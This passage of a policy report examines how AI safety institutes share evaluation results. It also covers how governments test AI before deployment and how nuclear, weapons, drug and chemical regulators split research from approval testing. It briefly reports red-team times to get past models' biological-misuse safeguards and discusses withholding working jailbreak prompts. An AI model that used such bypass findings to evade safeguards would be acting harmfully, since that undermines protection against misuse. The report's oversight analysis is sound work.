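The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, with CAISI as host (NIST, 2026). The network published its conclusions in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and match the elicitation to that purpose. They should check transcripts for faults, include estimates of uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They should also report each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, with main findings that a non-specialist can understand.

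They did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, what to prioritise when money is short, how to test whole AI systems rather than models, or how flexible report templates should be. They also left open what information evaluators should share. This partly undermines the agreement on repeatable tests, because nobody can repeat a test without knowing how it worked.

The network's first guide to good practice followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always scoring different models' answers in the same way, but allows evaluators to adapt prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. This guidance would have helped with SQuAD 2.0, where the institutes mixed the two approaches.

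The guide covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out agent tasks, attacks on safeguards, expert assessments and uplift studies, which often matter most for a release. For now, the agreement is strongest on the tests that are easiest to standardise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says more work on agents will follow.

### Why outsiders often cannot check

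UK AISI relies on voluntary access, so a developer can make confidentiality a condition of access. The Trends Report does not name the models or companies behind its graphs, because the institute wanted to show trends rather than compare products. This makes some of the findings much less useful. For instance, UK AISI needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to get past those of another model released six months later. A company choosing between the two cannot tell from the report which model took longer.

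Developers also have trade secrets, such as how they train their models and design their filters, and evaluators need to keep their questions out of training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do this.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A list of successful jailbreaks would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that reports on biological tests can do harm just by drawing attention to a threat. Governments may also classify their methods and results. The American assessment under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the US centre has halted its public reports.

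Even when the report is public, the model may no longer be available. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and UK AISI was testing a stronger version within weeks. NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which cloud company runs it, so two laboratories that tested a model under the same name may not have tested the same thing.

Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy. That makes them a good choice for joint exercises, but they lag behind the closed models that governments worry about most.

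### What a report can disclose safely

Most of what a reader needs in order to judge a test is not dangerous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends being as open as possible by default and withholding specific details that could help an attacker or spoil the test. For a test of dangerous biological knowledge, its advice and that of NAAIMES might lead to a division like this:

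| Part of the report | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, type of questions, how experts checked them, a harmless example | The dangerous questions and answers |
| Sample size | Number of questions, repeats and people in any comparison group | Usually nothing |
| Model | Name, version, provider, settings, which safeguards were on | Trade secrets that do not affect how to read the result |
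| Elicitation | Hours of work, token budget, tools, number of approaches tried | Prompts that got past the safeguards |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, how often the automatic scorer disagreed with people | Usually nothing |
| Limits | Skills the test left out, known faults, the evaluator's ties to the developer | Details of weaknesses that nobody has fixed |

UK AISI already does some of this. Its biology and chemistry tests each have more than 280 private, open-ended questions. The Trends Report describes the subjects they cover and gives experts' average scores, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so readers can tell that the tests are hard without seeing the questions.

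Evaluators can neglect to report uncertainty, even though it is especially easy to publish. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 from a second model is weak evidence that the second model is better. Evaluators could also list, by number, the questions each model got right, without publishing the questions themselves. Others could then check whether a difference between two models came from a few unusual questions.

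Such reports have no single accepted format. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency and proposes a standard summary of each evaluation. ISED favours templates too, but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming. A reasonable compromise would be to require a few basic facts, such as the model version and the number of runs, and leave the rest flexible.

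### How much secrecy is worth it?

The best argument for secrecy is that an institute can always publish a withheld detail later, but it cannot take back a dangerous one once it is public. Openness can also reduce what an institute learns if developers respond by refusing access or training their models on the published tests.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. Singapore's error on GSM8K was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test and all three could compare code. If Singapore had tested the model alone and kept its methods secret, the wrong score might never have been corrected. The same error in a test of hacking ability could make a dangerous model look harmless.

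Secrecy can also leave important disagreements unresolved. The Trends Report mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found little overall benefit in their trial, and for growing cells they found no link between heavier use and success. The studies may have used different tasks, models or participants, or one of the results may be due to chance. Readers can't tell which, because UK AISI didn't report a sample size or comparison group for its claim. It could publish these details without revealing anything about how to make a virus, and it has said it hopes to release more of these results.

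The case for keeping dangerous questions and working attacks secret is therefore strong, but the case for withholding sample sizes, error rates and scoring methods is weak. Model names fall in between. Naming a model with a serious weakness could attract attackers before the developer fixes it, but there is much less reason to keep the name secret after the fix.

Delayed publication works well for problems that somebody can fix. An institute can tell the developer about a jailbreak at once and publish it when it no longer works. Delay does not help with instructions for making a pathogen, which remain dangerous for years. Delay also makes findings less useful for decisions. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, those of the best models will grow almost sixfold during a one-year delay. But outsiders can still check the method, which matters more for research.

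When the details must stay secret, an institute can show them to cleared reviewers. ISED suggests different reports for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum also proposes three tiers for biological tests. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

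Reviewers could have caught Singapore's mistake without making anything public. However, the public would then have to trust reviewers who can't fully explain their reasons. They would be more credible if they did not depend on the developer or the institute for income, and if they could publish their overall verdict, including any disagreements.

### Open tools and private questions

Evaluators can also publish the software that runs a test and keep only the questions private. UK AISI does this with Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. Inspect sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records the results. It also comes with many public benchmarks, and evaluators can build tests from separate parts, so they can change the tasks or the model without rewriting the rest.

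An institute can load secret questions into software that anyone can examine. Outsiders can run the software with harmless questions and look for faults, such as a scorer that misreads correct answers. A second institute with permission to see the secret questions can repeat the test with the same settings. The institutes in the first joint exercise used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's equivalent, partly to work out how to make such tools compatible.

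UK AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, a version of its framework for building and running cyber tests with AI agents. In August 2025, it added a toolkit for isolating agents during tests. Smaller institutes and universities can use these tools instead of writing their own, which saves money and makes results easier to compare.

Shared software also spreads mistakes. If every institute uses the same faulty scorer, their results will agree and still be wrong, so the most important tests are worth repeating with separately written code. Outsiders also can't tell from open software whether the private questions are good. Audits of SWE-bench found many faulty tasks even though that test was public.

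Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest private. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the published questions, while evaluators use the private ones to help detect contamination. If the two sets are equally hard and a model scores 90% on the public questions but 70% on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public set. ISED thinks evaluators need to hold back a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Institutes could also publish harmless private questions once they stop using them, so others can check old results without spoiling the next test.

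## What evidence does a public body need before it uses an AI system?

To decide whether to deploy an AI system, a public body needs evidence about the model together with the setting in which it will be used. It can learn a good deal about the model from published tests. But in a hospital or ministry, staff put their own records into the system, read the output under their own time pressure and then make decisions about people, who may be able to appeal.

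Suppose a benefits agency wants its staff to use a tool that summarises claimants' medical records. In every 1,000 cases, 80 summaries contain a mistake serious enough to cause a wrong decision. In a quiet office, staff check the summaries against the records and catch 60 of these mistakes, so 20 claimants get a wrong decision. In a busy office, staff catch only 20, so 60 claimants get a wrong decision. If staff would have got 40 cases wrong without the tool, it improves decisions in the quiet office and makes them worse in the busy one.

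With these invented numbers, a test of the model alone would find the same 80 mistakes for both offices. In practice, the number of mistakes could also differ, for instance if one office receives more handwritten notes.

Appeals also affect how many wrong decisions stand. If they correct half, 10 remain in the quiet office and 30 in the busy one. Claimants are less likely to win an appeal if nobody tells them that the official worked from a summary, because they won't know what to check.

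### Turning concerns into measurements

In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose context specification, a process an organisation uses to work out what to measure in a particular setting before it chooses any test.

The public body starts by identifying the people who will decide on the system, use it or be affected by it. It interviews them or runs workshops and surveys, and collects documents such as process maps and incident logs. A language model can help summarise the documents, but staff rarely write down their shortcuts or how rushed they are, so somebody usually has to ask them.

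The organisation then groups people's concerns and turns each into a construct, a property that evaluators cannot observe directly and have to measure through signs. For example, over-reliance on a tool is a construct, and a recruiter's acceptance of a bad recommendation is one sign of it. The organisation also describes how the system could produce each effect, which Holmes and colleagues call a linking mechanism.

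The organisation puts all this into a Context Brief, along with the decisions the system will influence and the main uncertainties. The brief separates questions that testers can answer on a computer from those that require watching people use the system. The organisation chooses its final metrics and methods only after completing the brief.

Holmes and colleagues use the example of a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is hiring rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. The operator wants to buy a tool that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that recruiters can ask about them. The concerns and constructs below come from the paper, while the possible observations are further suggestions.

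| Concern | Construct | Possible observation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per vacancy, including time spent correcting the tool |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often recruiters notice a candidate whom the tool has ranked far too high |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to answer for a bad shortlist |
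| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified people from different groups |

The rail operator's recruiters have many applications and little time, and they increasingly trust the top-ranked candidates. They might follow the ranking because they are rushed, or let the chatbot's summary shape their view of a candidate before they read the application. The evaluators therefore need to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, whether they move candidates up or down, and whether anyone records these changes.

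A low rate of overruling could mean that the ranking is good or that nobody checks it. An evaluator could find out which by giving two groups of recruiters the same applications in different orders. If the same candidates do much better when they appear at the top, the recruiters are relying on the order.

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the rail operator is hypothetical and cannot replace empirical observations or fully capture the politics of a real organisation. The example shows that the method can produce sensible questions, but not that organisations make better decisions when they use it. The method also needs good internal documents and skills that many organisations lack. There is also some risk that managers who have already chosen a system will decide whose concerns get into the brief.

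### What American agencies have to do

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, imposes minimum requirements on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it plays this role in hiring, benefits, asylum or medical diagnosis. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

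Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it has to run tests that reflect the outcomes it expects in real use. If the vendor won't share the model or code, the agency can query the service and study the answers, or have the vendor run test data and return the results. The agency also has to write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, and compares the expected benefit with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

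The agency must also train the system's operators, monitor its performance and, when appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. However, OMB does not specify how accurate a system must be or how many cases an agency must test, so a weak test could satisfy the rules. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, also found the guidance unclear on how to evaluate systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*).

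Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the requirements where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

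An agency can also decide that a system in a presumed high-impact category is not high-impact. So far, this has mattered more than waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact systems in use and stopped using four others. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact, and hardly any agency used a waiver.

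The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, encouraged this approach in August. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the office considers AI that helps evaluate applicants probably not high-impact. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, this includes résumé screening, provided that the official making the decision independently reviews the underlying record. The office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that agencies had too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

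He has a point about uses such as drafting job descriptions. But for résumé screening, the exemption assumes that the AI is only an aid, which is what the rail operator most needed to investigate. That is true if recruiters review every record, but if they are rushed and follow the AI's recommendations, its output becomes a principal basis for the decision. An agency can't tell which is happening without watching recruiters work, yet once it classifies the system as low-impact, it no longer has to test this before use.

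### What British departments are advised to do

British guidance gives departments more discretion. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a framework from the government's community of software testers that covers both the model and the whole system around it, including data flows and user interfaces. The depth of testing depends on the risk. A tool that corrects typing errors needs only light checks, while one that makes legal determinations about individuals may need an external audit.

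Testing usually ends with a report that recommends proceeding, proceeding with conditions or doing more work. A senior official or governance board then decides. Before launch, the department should also check that staff can overrule the system, shut it down and return to manual work. Boban warns that staff may gradually lose the skills to do this.

Boban describes the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", so departments can deviate from it without permission. They still have to obey laws such as the Equality Act 2010, and some have stricter rules of their own. The Ministry of Justice's *AI governance framework*, for example, assigns mandatory responsibilities to staff and calls for evidence that error rates are acceptable.

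*New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*, from the government's Evaluation Task Force, covers impact evaluation, which tests whether using a system changed outcomes. It explains that digital specialists usually evaluate the model's accuracy and safety, while social researchers evaluate its impact. This division makes sense, but the two groups need to talk to each other, because a department can learn little from a model's error rate until it knows how many of those errors its staff will catch.

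HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to consider an experiment first and to record how the existing process works before AI changes it. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), which covers a revision of the government's main evaluation handbook, adds that departments should register their plans in advance where proportionate.

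| | American rules for high-impact AI | British guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding on federal agencies outside intelligence | A baseline that departments can adapt |
| Evidence before use | Realistic tests, an impact assessment and an independent internal review | Tests of the system and model in proportion to the risk, usually with a recommendation |
| Evidence of benefit | Expected benefit compared with the existing process | Impact evaluation, using an experiment where feasible |
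| Who accepts the risk | An official who signs the assessment | A senior official or governance board |
| Who can waive it | The agency's Chief AI Officer, in writing | No waiver needed, though the law and departmental rules still apply |

### Is the result about the tool or the department?

The Home Office has tried AI in asylum decisions, which are among the most serious a government makes. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines one tool that summarises cases and another that searches policy. The Home Office published an evaluation of the trials in April 2025. The search tool was in use by November, and the department intended to put the summary tool into live use in January 2026.

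The department said it used the tools to "aid efficiency". Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, argues that saving money should never justify weaker legal protections. Time savings alone cannot settle this disagreement, because a caseworker who stops checking the original record also saves time. A trial must also measure the quality of decisions, perhaps by asking experienced officials to review a sample without knowing which caseworkers used AI.

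Good evidence on such outcomes is scarce. According to HM Treasury's guidance, there have been few impact evaluations of AI in government. Yet AI tools are unusually easy to evaluate this way, because a department can control exactly who has access. It can choose at random who gets the tool, or who gets it first. If everyone already has access, it can encourage or train a random half of the staff to use it and then compare the two halves.

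The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025) recommends combining an impact evaluation with routine monitoring and a process evaluation, which examines whether staff use the tool as intended.

These extra measurements help other departments decide which results apply to them. In the benefits example, a trial in the quiet office might report only that 2% of decisions were wrong, which would not tell the busy office what to expect. Suppose the trial also reported that 8% of summaries contained a serious mistake and that staff caught 75% of those mistakes. The 8% should apply to any office with similar records, because it depends mainly on the tool. The busy office would still have to measure how many mistakes its own staff catch, since that depends on each office's workload, training and habits.

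Time savings are harder to attribute to the tool alone, since they also depend on how the office worked before. An office with well-organised records may save little time with a tool that would greatly help a less organised one.

Small departments also have too few staff for a reliable trial. Suppose cases take two hours on average, and caseworkers' average times vary with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. A simple trial would need about 100 caseworkers with the tool and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-minute saving at the usual 5% significance level. A department with only 20 caseworkers cannot run that trial alone.

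Ten such departments could run the trial together, each giving the tool to a random half of its staff. They would get a useful estimate of the average saving, but not of the saving in any one department. With ten caseworkers in each group, a single department's estimate would have a standard error of about 13 minutes, which is more than the saving it hoped to find. The joint trial would produce research evidence about the tool, but each department would still need to check whether its own records and ways of working resembled those of the others.

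### Can every agency afford its own tests?

The obvious objection to local testing is the amount of work it takes. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that American agencies listed about 3,600 uses for 2025. Many of these were still pilots or plans, and only some were high-impact, but the total excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Edwards reports that CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. A central institute could not test every use, and most agencies do not have the staff to run a trial of each system.

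CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration (GSA) is an attempt to share some of the work. The two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2026 (NIST, 2026, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*). It concerns USAi, a GSA platform on which federal employees can try models from different companies. GSA promotes the platform as a way to explore models before making procurement decisions. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

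CAISI agreed to help GSA test the performance, security and functions of AI systems in real users' workflows. They would write guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and create tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. GSA also promised checklists that agencies could apply to their own missions, and said the partnership would help agencies avoid duplicated work and lower costs.

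The partnership could therefore link central testing to purchasing, which CAISI's tests of dangerous abilities do not do. For example, an agency buying software to summarise medical records would benefit from a careful comparison of ten models' summaries. The agreement is still only a plan. Showing that the approach works would require evidence that agencies buy different systems because of the tests, and that those systems perform better in use.

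A central institute could screen products, leaving agencies to confirm that the best ones work locally. Suppose 25 agencies are considering the same ten tools, and a local trial of one tool costs $100,000. If every agency tried every tool, they would spend $25 million in total. If the institute screened each tool for $200,000 and each agency then tried only the most promising one, the total would be $4.5 million.

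Funders in international development, where money for trials is also tight, get similar advice. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises them to ask for a model's test results before they require an impact assessment, because an unreliable model is unlikely to improve anyone's life. But good test results are not enough. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* points out that students can use a tutoring app heavily without truly learning.

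Screening works best for properties that change little between agencies, such as speed or security, and poorly for over-reliance, which depends on the staff. The central institute should reject a tool only for faults that no agency could compensate for, such as leaking confidential records, because agencies can catch a wrongly approved tool in their own trials but will never learn that a rejected tool would have suited them. It should report other weaknesses so that agencies know what to check.

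Local confirmation does not always take much time or money. The benefits agency could run the tool on 59 past cases drawn at random and compare the summaries with the records. If no summary contained a serious mistake, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such mistakes would be just under 5%. If the rate were 8%, as in the example, staff would almost certainly find at least one. They could do this in a few days, without the tool affecting any decisions. A short pilot could then measure how many mistakes staff catch when they are busy.

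The greater danger is that agencies will treat a central test as approval and skip the local check. Several had trouble meeting OMB's requirements even with a year's notice, so they would be tempted to rely on an official-looking score. GSA could reduce this risk by publishing each score with a short list of what the test did not measure and the buyer still has to check.

Agencies also need to repeat some of these checks. OMB requires them to plan for reassessment after a significant modification, which can be a change in the software or in the context of use. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* similarly advises organisations to ask whether the baseline or the implementation has changed so much that an old evaluation is no longer informative. For example, if the busy office hires more staff, it may catch more of the tool's mistakes even though the tool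 is the same.

Local results can also help other buyers. The Government Accountability Office has recommended that GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases so that other agencies can apply them. GAO reports that all four agreed. The lessons would be most useful if they included the tool's error rate, the share of errors that staff caught and the type of records involved. An agency with similar records could start from the reported error rate and spend its money on measuring the share of errors its own staff catch.

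## How have other fields divided research from approval testing?

Governments had to divide research from approval testing long before AI. Regulators of reactors, weapons, medicines and chemicals need general knowledge that lasts for years, and they also need evidence about one product by a deadline. The United States arranges this work differently in each field, and since 2025 it has made deep cuts to two of these arrangements.

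### Nuclear power

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, licensed reactors and controlled most research on reactor safety. Combining these roles became a problem in the early 1970s, during a dispute over emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The mock-up was too crude to show that the cooling would fail in a real reactor, but the tests left the licensing staff without good evidence that it would work. Meanwhile, the commission's research managers were giving priority to a new type of reactor.

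Congress abolished the commission in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The act gave research and development to a new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new regulator has five members who serve five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

But Congress also gave the regulator an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which does or commissions the research needed for licensing. The Act describes the office's purpose as "confirmatory assessment". Confirmatory research independently checks the methods and data behind a safety claim. A company that wants a licence still has to produce the evidence about its own reactor.

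Suppose a company uses a computer model to calculate that its reactor fuel would reach 1,000°C after a pipe break, below the limit of 1,200°C. A licensing reviewer checks that the calculation fits the reactor's design. A confirmatory researcher breaks a pipe in a test facility, measures the temperature and compares it with the model's prediction for that test. If the model's predictions are usually 300 degrees too low, the company can't rely on its figure, and neither can any other company that used the model.

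The regulator ran experiments like this at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, a small working reactor in Idaho. In the first large pipe-break test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the licensing models predicted. Ten years later, the regulator relied on this and other research when it let companies use more realistic models if they accounted for the uncertainty. A single research programme could therefore inform decisions about many reactors.

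The arrangement did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Researchers and licensing staff had both concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Four years earlier, a government-sponsored study had suggested that small leaks deserved more attention. Researchers who work closely with a regulator can easily neglect the same dangers as the regulator.

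The Act's provisions are meant to keep the research useful without letting the licensing staff control it. The licensing office can recommend research, but the research office has its own director. Other federal agencies must provide research services if the regulator asks and pays for them. The regulator can therefore use the Department of Energy's laboratories instead of building its own, although that department also promotes nuclear power.

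### Weapons

Military laboratories, universities and companies do most general weapons research. The Pentagon then tests each weapon in two ways. Engineers use developmental tests to find faults and check that the weapon meets its technical specifications. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines the second kind, operational testing, as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

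Before 1983, each U.S. military service generally planned, ran and reported its own operational tests, according to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998). In the 1970s, the services set up test commands independent of the weapons' developers, but each command reported to its own service's chief of staff.

The U.S. military services often went ahead with a weapon despite bad test results. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, told senators that the Navy's testers had found the F/A-18 aircraft's range inadequate for attack missions and recommended against approving it for service. The Navy recommended full production anyway, because it believed it had fixed the problems or soon would. A summary for Congress left out the range problem.

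The Air Force approved new electronics for its B-52 bombers in July 1979, eleven months before operational testing began. The testers had only a few of the simulators they needed to imitate enemy defences, and some of those malfunctioned. The test manager was not convinced that the system would work against the enemy, but the Air Force deployed it.

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation later in 1983. The military services still run most of the tests, but the Director must approve the test plans for major weapons in writing. Afterwards, the Director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

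The law protects the Director's independence. The Director doesn't answer to the officials who buy weapons, and can advise on developmental testing but can't take responsibility for it. The U.S. Code also bars the weapon's manufacturer from helping conduct the operational test, although its employees can do any jobs they would do in combat. Congress must receive the Director's report in exactly the same form as the Secretary of Defense does, and the Pentagon can't make a final decision on full production until Congress has the report.

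However, the Pentagon can buy a weapon that the Director considers ineffective, as long as it waits for the Director's report. This makes the office the closest of the four precedents to UK AISI, which also tests products without the power to approve or reject them. Unlike UK AISI, the Director can insist on an adequate test and make the buyer wait for the results.

The office had a mixed start. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that its new director, John Krings, had questioned the value of key trials of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The defense secretary cancelled the gun within weeks, though its faults were already well known. Three years later, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that tests under the office's oversight were still inadequate and tended to overstate how well weapons would perform in combat. When some members of Congress tried to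 abolish the office in 1995, a senator who had helped write the 1983 law defended it (Congressional Record, 1995).

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a later audit, was much more positive. It examined 13 weapons and found that the office had made testing more thorough and realistic. One example was the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that a soldier can carry. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's 1993 operational test. It considered technical tests sufficient for the new version and did not plan to run another operational test until a year after full production began.

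The Director insisted on an earlier test in which soldiers carried Javelin missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed pin and wiring assembly, which the Army replaced. The office also found that the Army had no tactics for using the Javelin, so it developed some.

The Director also made the Army test its new Apache helicopter alongside the old one, which served as a comparison group. The old helicopters hit their own side 34 times and the new ones never did. Testing only the new Apache would not have shown how much it had improved.

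GAO chose weapons whose testing the office was known to have influenced, so its 13 cases cannot show how often the office makes a difference. GAO also did not assess whether the extra tests were worth their cost, and the services often thought they were not. The office did not prevent rushed testing, either. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 1996 that 4 of 15 weapons had not been ready for their operational tests, because schedules often determined when tests began.

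GAO considered independence the basis of the office's effectiveness, but the office's legal independence did not prevent staff cuts. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

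GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office went from 89 civilian posts to 30 within a month, then up to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons, but the office still had almost four programmes for every civilian post, up from three. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach soldiers.

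The cuts also showed how much the office depended on one contractor. The Institute for Defense Analyses had to stop all its work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute managed the office's store of test data, so the stoppage disrupted access to it for about two months.

The office has since removed its public reports from its website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a Pentagon official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is real, because details that are harmless in separate reports can be dangerous together. But the office could have withheld only the most sensitive details instead of removing every report, including some that had been public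 for years. The law also requires it to publish its annual reports.

### Medicines

Drug companies run the trials of their own products, and regulators judge the results. In the United States, the company plans and pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plans before the first volunteer takes the drug. The company later submits its results, usually with data on individual patients. The FDA's doctors and statisticians can analyze the data themselves, and its inspectors can check the records at the hospitals. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

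Congress built this system in response to disasters. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to show through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked.

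Under this arrangement, the companies that hope to profit from a drug pay for its trials, so the FDA doesn't have to run thousands of trials itself. The disadvantage is that the company designs the study and has a strong interest in a favorable result. The FDA can limit this risk because it sees the detailed data and can refuse to approve the drug.

The FDA also has research laboratories, including a toxicology centre in Arkansas. Some of its scientists working on vaccines and other biological products divide their time between research and reviewing applications. In 2008, contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner, caused severe reactions and deaths. FDA scientists and outside researchers identified the contaminant, which the standard tests had missed, and developed tests that could detect it. This would have been much harder for an agency that only read companies' reports.

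Medical researchers call a treatment's performance in ideal conditions its efficacy and its performance in ordinary practice its effectiveness. Suppose a drug prevents 40% of strokes among people who take it every day. Nearly everyone in a closely supervised trial does, so its efficacy is about 40%. If half the patients in ordinary practice soon stop taking it, and they get no benefit and had the same initial risk as the rest, its effectiveness is only about 20%.

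American law requires companies to prove "effectiveness", but the trials they submit often measure something closer to efficacy. Operational testing of weapons comes closer to measuring effectiveness, because ordinary soldiers use the weapon under realistic conditions. A medical chatbot has the same gap between efficacy and effectiveness if it gives the right diagnosis when doctors write the questions but not when worried patients do.

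England gives these questions to different bodies. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides whether a company may sell a drug. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence then assesses whether the drug works well enough, compared with existing treatments and for its price, to recommend it to the National Health Service. A drug can be approved for sale but not recommended. The two decisions correspond roughly to releasing an AI system and deploying it.

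Even good trials can miss harm that takes time to appear. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that people taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo. Critics complained that the FDA's safety specialists had too little influence over the office that had approved the drug. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require studies after approval.

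### Chemicals

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides and industrial chemicals. A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to submit a large set of safety studies. For a new industrial chemical, the law requires no standard set of tests, so EPA staff often have to estimate its dangers from data on similar chemicals. In both cases, the EPA then decides whether the company can sell the product and under what conditions. Universities and government laboratories do most of the general research, and for decades the EPA also had a large research office.

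In the early 1980s many people suspected that regulators were adjusting their science to fit the decisions they wanted. An industry group proposed a central panel of scientists, outside the regulatory agencies, to assess risks. Congress asked for a study of such ideas, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

The report distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. It divides an assessment into four steps. Scientists first ask whether a substance can cause a disease. They then estimate how the risk changes with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter. Finally, they combine these answers to describe the danger to the population.

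An assessment can contain policy choices even if nobody discusses regulation. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10% of laboratory animals, and people receive a thousandth of the animals' dose. If the risk is proportional to the dose, one person in 10,000 will get a tumour. If doses that small are harmless, none will. The experiment can't show which assumption is right, so someone has to choose, and a cautious regulator would usually assume that the risk is proportional.

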